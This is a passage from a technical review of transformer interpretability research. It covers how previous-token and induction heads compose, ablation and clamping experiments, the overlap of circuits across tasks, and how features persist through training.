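The term with *w*ⱼ alone is key composition, where the earlier head changes the later head's key at a position. The term with *w*ᵢ alone is query composition, where the earlier head changes the later head's query. In the example, *r*₄ contains the token A and *w*₂ contains "A came before", so the match comes from key composition. The last term, in which the earlier head affects both the key and the query, tends to be small. Across all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2, its normalized strength was at most 0.35 times that of the weaker of the other two terms.

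In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later one copies. The two heads then act as a "virtual attention head", which moves information in two hops (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, 2025).

Elhage and colleagues' composition score estimates the strength of each connection from the weights alone. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives it as

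composition score = ‖M W_OV‖ ÷ (‖M‖ × ‖W_OV‖).

W_OV combines the earlier head's value and output weights. M is the later head's W_QK for key composition, the transpose of that W_QK for query composition, and the later head's own W_OV for value composition. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the earlier head writes to only one. The score is 1 if the later head reads only from that dimension, 0 if it reads only from the other, and 0.71 if it reads equally from both.

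A low score doesn't rule out strong dependence. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out that the score is affected by how strongly the matrices scale different directions. If the earlier head writes to two dimensions, ten times as strongly to one as to the other, and the later head reads only from the weaker one, the score is 0.10, even though the later head could rely entirely on that weak signal.

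### Removing the previous-token heads

Ablation tests whether a model uses the connection. It should work fairly well here, since Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that removing these heads did not seem to trigger self-repair. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters on 2,000 synthetic sequences. Each sequence contained a random pair of tokens, A B, and ended with A, so the correct next token was B. Xu removed every head that attended mainly to the previous token and gave it at least 100 times as much attention as a head that spreads its attention evenly would.

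| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Even the intact models had very low accuracy. Pythia got 81 of the 2,000 sequences right, OLMo 20 and OLMoE 96. That is still far better than chance, because A and B came from a range of about 9,900 tokens. But a sequence counts as correct only when B is the model's top prediction, so a modest fall in B's logit could be enough to eliminate the few successes. An accuracy of zero therefore doesn't show that the induction heads stopped working, or how much weaker they became.

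The comparison with random heads is also weaker than it looks. Xu gives identical control figures for a different experiment that removed only three or four induction heads, so the figures probably don't come from removing eight or nine random heads in the same layers as the previous-token heads. Results for larger random sets can vary widely. In a related test on Pythia, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36.05 per cent after removing each of nine random sets matched to a group of 11 heads. Xu could not explain why removing some random heads made the model so much better at the task.

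OLMoE lost most of its accuracy even in the control. In OLMo and OLMoE, the previous-token set also overlapped with the induction set, so Xu removed some induction heads when removing the previous-token heads. Only Pythia had no overlap, so its result is the best evidence of the three, but it needs a control of the right size.

A 124-million-parameter model with a baseline accuracy of 16.1 per cent allows a better test of single heads. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. The model had at least nine previous-token heads, and the three that Xu tested did not include the one that attended most sharply to the previous token. The small effect could therefore mean that other previous-token heads compensated for the one removed, or that the three tested mattered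 little.

### Many-to-many wiring

The connections between these heads are easier to see in a network that performs its task almost perfectly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) trained a small attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorize them. For a while, it chose between the two labels in the sequence with 50 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

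Several second-layer heads became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Head 3 alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well. Singh and colleagues concluded that the heads' contributions add up, and that removing them one at a time can make useful heads look irrelevant. Near-perfect accuracy also may not reveal damage, because a network can lose part of its margin without making more mistakes.

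Researchers identified three previous-token heads in the first layer (heads 1, 2 and 5). To find out how the second layer used them, they removed all three while keeping either that layer's attention patterns or its values the same as in the intact network. They then repeated this with the other five first-layer heads.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns held fixed | Accuracy with values held fixed |
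|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads therefore mattered almost entirely because they influenced where the second layer attended, as the two-step circuit predicts. The other five heads mattered mainly because they influenced what it copied (value composition). Accuracy stayed well above 50 per cent without the three previous-token heads, so some of the other five must also have helped with matching.

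Singh and colleagues then kept only one head in each layer at a time, with the values held fixed. They counted a path as active if it did better than guessing between the two labels.

| Previous-token head | Induction heads it could support alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 |

The strongest path, from previous-token head 2 to induction head 3, reached 90 per cent by itself. Removing previous-token heads one at a time instead made it seem that only head 2 mattered. A version of the composition score also identified the main key connection and the main value connection, but it was much noisier than the ablations.

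This is mostly a case of either-input dependence, since induction head 3 can work with any of the three previous-token heads.

### Dependence during training

All of these ablations were on trained networks. Computation in these networks runs only forwards, so removing an induction head can't affect the previous-token heads in earlier layers, and any damage between the two can only run from previous-token heads to induction heads. This damage shows that induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, but not that previous-token heads could have formed without induction heads.

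During training, influence also runs backwards. The gradient for an early head depends on how the later layers use its output, so a previous-token head may form only because an induction head makes it useful. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which three quantities have to multiply to the right value. With single numbers whose right values are all 1, the loss is

loss = ½(1 − *abc*)²,

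and the gradient with respect to *a* is −(1 − *abc*) × *bc*. Let *a* stand for the previous-token step, *b* for matching and *c* for copying. If all three start at 0.1, the gradient for *a* has a size of about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. Each part learns slowly until the others are useful, and then all three improve quickly together. This produces a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

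### Supplying parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues tested this idea on the real circuit by clamping, or fixing part of a network's computation at its ideal result throughout training. If the network's slowness in learning that part was delaying the rest of the circuit, clamping it should shorten or remove the plateau. To keep the experiment simple, they trained a network with only one active second-layer head, head 3.

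| What they supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Writing that token to the stream, matching and copying | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's output | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
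| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The induction head's attention | Copying | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| The previous-token head's output and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

Supplying attention to the right position changed little, so that step was not the bottleneck. Supplying the previous-token head's full output made the induction head form much faster, so its formation does seem to depend on that output. Part of the speed-up may be artificial, because this clamp also kept the previous-token information separate from the original tokens, whereas a normal network mixes them in the same stream. Copying, which earlier work had tended to treat as easy, was a third part that delayed the others.

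More varied data delayed the circuit's formation, but which part caused the delay depended on what was varied. With more kinds of character, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. With more labels, copying became much harder to learn, but matching did not.

When the researchers used a clamp to supply copying alone, the previous-token step and matching still had to develop together, and the plateau remained. When they also supplied the previous-token output, the plateau nearly disappeared. Matching may therefore depend on the previous-token head to develop, or each may depend on the other. These clamps can't distinguish the two possibilities, because none supplied a finished induction head and left the previous-token head to form.

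Singh and colleagues also gave a new network the first layer of a trained network. The second layer learned much faster when both networks had started from the same random weights. Previous-token heads from different networks do the same job but write in different directions, and a later head has to learn which directions to read. A replacement head would therefore need to write in directions that the existing induction heads already read, or the induction heads would have to adapt to it.

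### Removing the reason to form the circuit

A different kind of experiment, in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), bears on whether previous-token heads depend on induction heads. It used a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the model's induction circuit as two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked composition scores in such a circuit during training and found that the induction heads' key-composition scores with other first-layer heads fell in the later stages.

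Wang and Murfet estimated how giving extra weight to each token in the training text would affect each attention head. This let them pick out tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat". They then trained new models in which those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each setting. Almost no induction heads formed when the weight was zero, and at higher weights they formed sooner and were stronger. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with four times the weight often had three.

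The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. If they were useful mainly for other purposes, they should have formed even when the repeated pairs didn't count. This suggests that an early head can depend on a later one to form, even though the early head never depends on the later one in a forward pass. But the experiment removed the training signal for the whole circuit, and previous-token heads might help predict repeated pairs in some other way. A more direct test would leave the data unchanged and disable the second-layer heads throughout training.

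*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that briefly giving induction tokens extra weight had different effects at different points in training. The model normally formed induction heads at around step 7,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made them form sooner, while extra weight earlier in training delayed or prevented them. The result suggests that something else has to develop first, but it doesn't indicate that this is the previous-token head. Early weighting doesn't always cause a delay, since Wang and Murfet made the circuit form sooner with extra weight applied from the start.

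### When the circuit forms

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends mainly on how much text a model sees in each update:

updates before induction heads form = e^13.26 ÷ (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62).

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages reduces the number of updates by about 23 per cent but increases the total text by 55 per cent. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not improve them significantly. Repetition in the text affected how strong the heads became. The heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the passages contained naturally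 repeated pairs.

The formula gives when induction heads appear, but not whether previous-token heads come first. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for both in the same three billion-parameter models, Pythia, OLMoE and OLMo, but the saved checkpoints were too far apart to show which formed first. Pythia acquired five induction heads and 30 previous-token heads somewhere between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. OLMoE already had both types at its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens and reached 30 previous-token heads only by 117 billion, but this doesn't show that its induction heads came first, because a few previous-token heads may have formed much earlier than the thirtieth.

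The 124-million-parameter model has more closely spaced checkpoints. For each head, Xu recorded when its output first became highly varied across different texts. Induction heads reached that point at step 840 on average, and previous-token heads at step 1,556. The earliest head of each kind reached it at step 800. Most previous-token heads therefore seem to have developed too late to be needed for the induction heads to form, though the earliest could have been needed. This evidence is only indirect, because the measure tracks how varied a head's output is, not where the head attends.

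The set of heads that rely on a previous-token head can also change after the circuit forms, even if the task stays the same. Xu compared the induction heads at formation with those at the end of training in each of the billion-parameter models. Of the heads that were induction heads at either point, only about a third were at both. In OLMo, this was because new heads joined. In Pythia and OLMoE, some strong early induction heads also lost the induction attention pattern. Some of these began attending mainly to the first token of the text, and removing them no longer affected induction. Two in OLMoE instead began attending to earlier copies of the current token, and at least one of them still mattered for induction. Induction can therefore also depend on heads outside the two-step circuit. Another OLMoE head attended to earlier copies of the current token throughout training and was never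 an induction head, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

### Circuits that form in phases

An early head's function can also change when the later layer changes with it. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on a harder problem, in which the same item had a different label in each of three tasks. Each sequence gave four items with their labels from one task, followed by a new item. The network had to infer which task the labels came from and could not just copy the answer.

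Accuracy rose in three stages. At first, both layers attended only to the new item, and accuracy was 30 to 40 per cent. Next, the first layer began attending to the labels, which narrowed down the possible tasks, and accuracy reached about 75 per cent. Finally, the first layer began joining each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, while the second layer began attending to the labels. Accuracy then reached 100 per cent.

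The first and second layers' final roles appeared together, as one would expect if each is useful only with the other. The first layer also stopped performing a role that the network had been using, which is an example of a component changing along with those that depend on it. But these observations come from normal training, without clamping, so they don't show which change made the other possible.

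### The circuit's reach, chain depth and load

In Singh and colleagues' network, previous-token heads 1, 2 and 5 reach one, three and two induction heads respectively, counting only active paths. No one has tested individual pairs in the billion-parameter models, but the order of the layers limits how many induction heads a previous-token head can reach. Pythia's sharpest previous-token head is in layer 3, before all three of the model's induction heads, so it could reach all of them. OLMo's is in layer 11, after the induction heads in layers 2 and 4, so it could reach only the third, in layer 12. These counts cover only the induction circuit, and a previous-token head may have many dependents outside it.

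Not counting the output, a previous-token head has a chain depth of 1 and an induction head has a chain depth of 0. Both values are minimums, because other components may use what the induction head writes.

Load depends heavily on whether researchers remove heads one at a time or together. In the 124-million-parameter model, each of the previous-token heads that Xu removed had a load of at most 1 percentage point on the induction task. In Singh and colleagues' network, the three previous-token heads had a combined load of about 30 points with the second layer's values held fixed. In Pythia, removing all eight eliminated the model's 4 points of accuracy. None of these experiments measured how much removing previous-token heads raises a language model's loss on ordinary text, so the heads' load across everything the model does is still unknown.

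## Does reuse across tasks make a component more depended upon?

The experiments on previous-token heads covered only one task. Researchers can also find the circuits for several tasks and check which components those circuits share. A component used in many tasks might be among the most depended upon in the network. But reuse alone is weak evidence of this, because a component can serve different purposes in different tasks, and because even a widely used component may have no other components in the network that depend on it.

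### Counting shared components

Researchers usually score every component on each task, by ablation or a gradient estimate, and take the highest-scoring ones as the task's circuit. They then compare two circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = components in both circuits ÷ components in at least one of them.

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The result depends heavily on the cutoff for membership. Suppose a network has seven components, Q to W, and two tasks rank them differently:

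| Cutoff | Circuit for task 1 | Circuit for task 2 | In both | In at least one | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | Q, R | V, W | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top 4 | Q, R, S, T | V, W, S, T | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Top 6 | Q, R, S, T, U, V | V, W, S, T, U, Q | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |

The last figure means little, because any two sets of six out of seven share at least five members. If two circuits are each a random fraction *p* of a large network, their expected index is about *p* ÷ (2 − *p*). This is 0.05 for circuits that take up a tenth of the network and 0.33 for those that take up half.

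*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searched Gemma-9B for the attention heads it needs to tell correct from incorrect grammar, arithmetic and word problems. The search was run 20 times, and the heads were ranked by how often it selected them. With a loose cutoff, the grammar and arithmetic circuits overlapped by about 20 per cent. A stricter cutoff, which kept only the heads selected most often, reduced this to about 9 per cent, slightly below the overlap between arithmetic and word problems.

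This counts against the idea that a task's most important heads are also the most widely shared. But stricter cutoffs produce smaller circuits, which overlap less by chance. The selected heads also varied between runs, so even two searches on the same task would not have matched perfectly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that even circuits for different versions of the same task had an average overlap of only 0.30 to 0.66, counting the top 5 per cent of connections.

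### Repairing one task with another's circuit

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provided much of the early support for the idea that circuits share parts. It compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, and it always did. In the second, the prompt described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one, and the model answered correctly 49.6 per cent of the time.

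In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word, middle heads use this to direct the mover heads, and the mover heads copy the answer. The main difference is in the middle step, where the name task uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour task uses other heads to steer them towards the object in the question. With a cutoff at the top 2 per cent of heads in each step, the circuits shared 25 of their combined 32 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.78. By contrast, a circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit.

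The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, but the size of this increase is not very informative because the researchers had specified which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The mover heads therefore respond to the inhibition heads in both tasks, even though the inhibition heads were not in the colour circuit.

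The overlap was weaker in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were the same in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the top ten heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads in both tasks, so two tasks can share a function even when few of their most important heads are the same. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) similarly reports that searches on different kinds of relation selected different heads, but that the selections repeatedly included a common part whose effect carried over to other relations.

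### Circuits that damage every task

A high overlap can also be misleading if the shared components are ones that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this by checking whether removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

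They scored each model's components on 1,000 examples of every task, using integrated gradients and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a modified backward signal. For each example, they listed the top 10 per cent of components. A task's circuit was the set of components that appeared on at least half of its lists. They then set each circuit's activations to zero, measured accuracy on all six tasks, and calculated

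specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit.

They also measured consistency, the share of each example's list that the task's circuit covers. They did all this twice, first with whole heads and MLP blocks as the units, then with single neurons from the MLP blocks.

| Unit and scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean, in percentage points) |
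|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of whole components, examples of the same task used much the same circuit, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. When circuits were made of neurons, removing the task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but that circuit covered only a small part of what the model used on any one example. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

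Li and Subramani also split pairs of component circuits into a shared part and a part specific to one task. Removing the shared part usually did the most damage. Removing a task-specific part hurt other tasks about as much as its own, except that removing the part specific to addition eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from the size of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and they filled most of the 24 places on each example's list when components were ranked by integrated gradients. Two sets of 22 blocks chosen at random from 26 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.73. The actual overlap in the two Gemma models averaged 0.83 and 0.88. Removing that many blocks would probably reduce accuracy to near zero on any task, and it can't fall below zero, so the tiny specificity gap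 doesn't show that every task depends on the blocks equally. A random control can't correct for this, because a circuit with 22 of the 26 blocks leaves only four others to choose from.

The scoring method also strongly affects which components are included in a circuit. For the same task, the component circuits produced by integrated gradients and relevance patching had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that integrated gradients produced for different tasks.

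### The 17 components that six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits found with integrated gradients shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of those in the model, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani checked where the three heads attended from the last position of 16 prompts per task. One is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the start of the text, where there is usually nothing useful to copy. It put 76 per cent of its attention on the marker that opens the text and 10 per cent on the body of the prompt. Another put 74 per cent on the body, often on the words that mattered most, such as the digits in addition and the names in the name task. The third divided its attention between the opening marker and the prompt.

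An attention sink might be important to every task because it helps keep activations in the range where later layers work well. If it does this by adding the same vector on every text, zero ablation would cause damage but mean ablation would not. The sink in Llama must do more than add a constant vector, because integrated gradients gave it a nonzero score, and they give zero to any component whose output is the same on the normal and altered texts. Constant outputs also can't explain most of the damage from removing whole circuits, because mean ablation did similar damage.

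Components that do general upkeep can also have outputs that vary from text to text. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use, but they did not test this. If so, the tasks do depend on the blocks, but the overlap doesn't show that the model solves the tasks in the same way.

### Smaller units

Two tasks can both need an MLP block but use different neurons or features inside it, so they don't necessarily share a computation. Counting connections is one way to look more closely. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

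Every circuit contained every MLP block, but the circuits mostly used different connections, with a median overlap of only 0.11 between pairs of circuits. This is still well above chance, because the circuits typically contained only 1 to 3 per cent of all connections. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to, which are almost the same task, had an overlap of only 0.43. When the researchers ran one task using only another task's circuit, the median performance was 1 to 14 per cent of the full model's, depending on the kinds of task.

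Neuron circuits overlap even less. In Li and Subramani's study, the overlap was at most 0.19 for any two tasks except the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. The overlap is low partly because of the membership rule, which excludes a neuron from both circuits if it makes the list on 40 per cent of the examples in each task, even though both tasks often use it. The specificity gap is stronger evidence that the tasks rely on different neurons, because it is based on the damage from removing them.

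Features gave similar results to neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of baseline accuracy for sparse autoencoder features and 29.7 per cent for neurons. Average consistency was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons. In the name task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing the top features for each individual example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. The features that a task uses most often may therefore have a small load.

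Other studies have found neurons that serve several tasks, though often related ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent but affected tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports that some models have neurons that influence all seven tasks tested. Single neurons can therefore affect several tasks, but we can't identify them from a circuit made of whole MLP blocks.

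### Separating shared computation from shared location

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that an attention head used by several tasks may produce a different output in each. Two tasks may also share components only because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that if both tasks require a yes or no, the shared components may only be processing the answer.

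In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested what changes when only the task changes. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B three numbered facts about which invented places were linked, then asked whether the link in Fact 1 was present. To the model's early activations, they added the average difference between activations when the prompt asked about Fact 2 and when it asked about Fact 1. With the prompt and weights unchanged, both models now answered the question about Fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers.

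The same heads now responded to a different fact. In one late head in Gemma, the share of the response due to Fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points. The head may still have been performing the same operation, if it simply passes on whichever fact the question asks for. Restoring either of the two tested heads to its original output reversed less than 2 per cent of the change in the answer. A head's response can therefore change almost completely from one task to another even when the head has little effect on the answer.

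A more direct test would remove only the part of a component's output that matters for one task. A researcher could find the directions in which the output differs between normal and altered texts for task 1, remove them on both tasks, and compare the damage with that from removing other directions of the same size. If task 2 is also damaged, and through the same later components, the two tasks share a computation, whereas damage to task 1 alone means they only use the same component. The two tasks should have different answer formats, since shared answer processing could otherwise produce the same result.

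*Weight Patching* (2026) describes a related test on groups of neurons. Researchers restored 2,000 neurons they had identified for one of six instruction-following tasks and measured recovery on all six. Recovery was usually greatest on the task the neurons had been identified for.

### Breadth, reach and load

Breadth is the number of tasks that rely on a component. To avoid choosing a cutoff, it can be calculated from the component's load on each task:

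breadth = (sum of the loads)² ÷ (sum of the squared loads).

If the loads on four tasks are all equal, breadth is 4. If only one task has any load, breadth is 1. Loads of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 nats give a breadth of 0.16 ÷ 0.10 = 1.6. Negative loads, which occur when removing the component improves performance, have to be left out and reported separately.

Breadth doesn't replace reach or load, as three invented components show:

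| Component | Load on each of four tasks (nats) | Total load (nats) | Breadth | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General early component | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 20 |
| Specialised early component | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 20 |
| Late copying head | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |

The late copying head resembles a mover head, which many tasks can use just before the output. It has high breadth but isn't entrenched, because it has no dependents. The two early components have the same reach, but changing the specialised one would disrupt only one task. The general early component is therefore the best candidate for entrenchment across the whole network.

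Reach also has to be measured separately for each task, because a component's dependents can change. When Mohapatra and Bassett switched a small Falcon model from checking a two-step path to checking a direct link, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled, while its influence on a later point in the residual stream fell by about a fifth. A component with 5 dependents in each of four tasks could have between 5 and 20 different dependents in total, so a profile should give both the total and the number that recur across tasks.

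Breadth also depends on which tasks the researcher includes. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks were multiple-choice, and one of the three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B attended unusually strongly to the answer labels in all three of those tasks. The formula could give that head a breadth of 3 for performing a single function. Tasks with the same format or nearly the same neuron circuit should therefore count as one task.

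## Do features that form early become the ones later features depend on?

The measures so far describe a finished network. Its training history might also show which features the rest depend on, because later features can use the output of earlier ones. Experiments that interfere with training have found one later ability that needs an earlier structure, and another that develops largely without the structure that seemed to lead to it. Features that form early and last to the end of training therefore don't necessarily have many others depending on them, and the main study of such features doesn't show that they do.

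### Following a feature through training

Researchers can find the same head or neuron at any checkpoint by its position in the network, but features have no fixed position. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint produces a numbered list of features, and feature 12 on that list is unrelated to feature 12 from another checkpoint's autoencoder.

One solution is to train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint and match features that are active on the same text. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026) recorded every feature's activation at the same 20,000 token positions. They correlated each feature at one checkpoint with each feature at the next, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A pair counted as the same feature only if its correlation was at least 0.5. Two features active on mostly the same plural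 nouns would therefore count as one, even if they write in different directions.

These chains can break for reasons unrelated to the network. Li found that the list of active features depends partly on the autoencoder's random initialization, so a feature may seem to vanish only because the next autoencoder did not recover it.

The other solution is a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Each feature has one activation for a given token, which the crosscoder computes from all the checkpoints together, but a separate output direction for each checkpoint:

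reconstruction at checkpoint *t* = sum over features of (activation × output direction at *t*) + a constant.

The training penalty shrinks a feature's output vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help the reconstruction. The vector's length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from the network's activations. The classifiers tended to make fewer errors when the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

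*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same method to the weights that convert the final residual stream into logits. There, a feature can also switch on or off for a token at individual checkpoints while keeping its number. A crosscoder removes the need for matching, but the checkpoints share each activation, so it is poorly suited to showing a feature that gradually changes what it responds to. Such a feature might look like one feature fading while another grows.

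Ge and colleagues found that some features existed in the random network before training, while most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Most features that formed during training lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. One would expect this order if induction depends on previous-token information, but the order alone doesn't show that it does.

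A feature can also persist after it has stopped mattering. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time and used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement. They then calculated

relative effect at checkpoint *t* = size of the effect at *t* ÷ total size of the effects at all the checkpoints.

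They compared Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while a feature for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy was already above 90 per cent at 4 billion tokens and stayed stable, so training kept changing which features the model used for an ability it already had. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, where each of three features was the main contributor to agreement across an intervening phrase at a different point in training. Some early features are therefore replaceable, at least for this task.

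### The persistent features in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues asked whether the features that last are the ones the network relies on. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, using autoencoders on four layers of each model. They counted a feature as persistent if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which gave 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, 73 per cent of the persistent features in the smaller model and 59 per cent of those in the larger were present.

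The rule for persistence partly guarantees this result. A feature that forms at step 80,000 can appear at no more than three checkpoints, so it can't count as persistent however much the final network relies on it. Stecher and colleagues also tried stricter rules on the smaller model. When they required a feature to appear at all six checkpoints, every persistent feature was by definition present at step 1,000. Under every rule, 37 persistent features were present at step 1,000, and the stricter rules excluded only features that formed later.

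A feature's activity at step 1,000 also partly predicted whether it would persist, with an AUC of 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. An AUC of 0.80 means that, given one feature that will persist and one that won't, the prediction ranks the persistent one higher 80 per cent of the time. Persistent features are still hard to pick out, because they are rare. The smaller model had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, of which 37 would persist. Only 4 of those were among the 37 that the prediction ranked highest, which is about nine times as many as expected by chance.

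The best predictor of whether a feature survived was how broadly it was active. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the broadest quarter of features survived from step 1,000 to the end of training, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. Part of this gap may come from the method, because Stecher and colleagues ignored features active on fewer than 0.5 per cent of token positions. A narrow feature could therefore disappear from the record after a small drop in how often it was active.

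### Arrows that mean overlap

Stecher and colleagues built a graph from overlaps in activity to see how the persistent features relate to the rest. They drew an arrow from a broad feature to a narrower one if the broad feature was active on a large enough share of the narrow one's tokens, and clearly more often than chance would predict. At the end of training, 64 per cent of the active features in the smaller model and 53 per cent in the larger one were either persistent or reachable from a persistent feature by following the arrows.

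The arrows don't show that one feature affects another, so they don't measure downstream reach. Suppose one feature is active at the start of every sentence, and another on the word "However", which usually starts a sentence. The graph would have an arrow from the first to the second, even if the network detects "However" directly from the token and would still do so without the sentence feature. In the example that Stecher and colleagues trace in most detail, 8 of the 15 features directly under a layer 8 feature are in layers 2 and 5, which are too early for it to affect.

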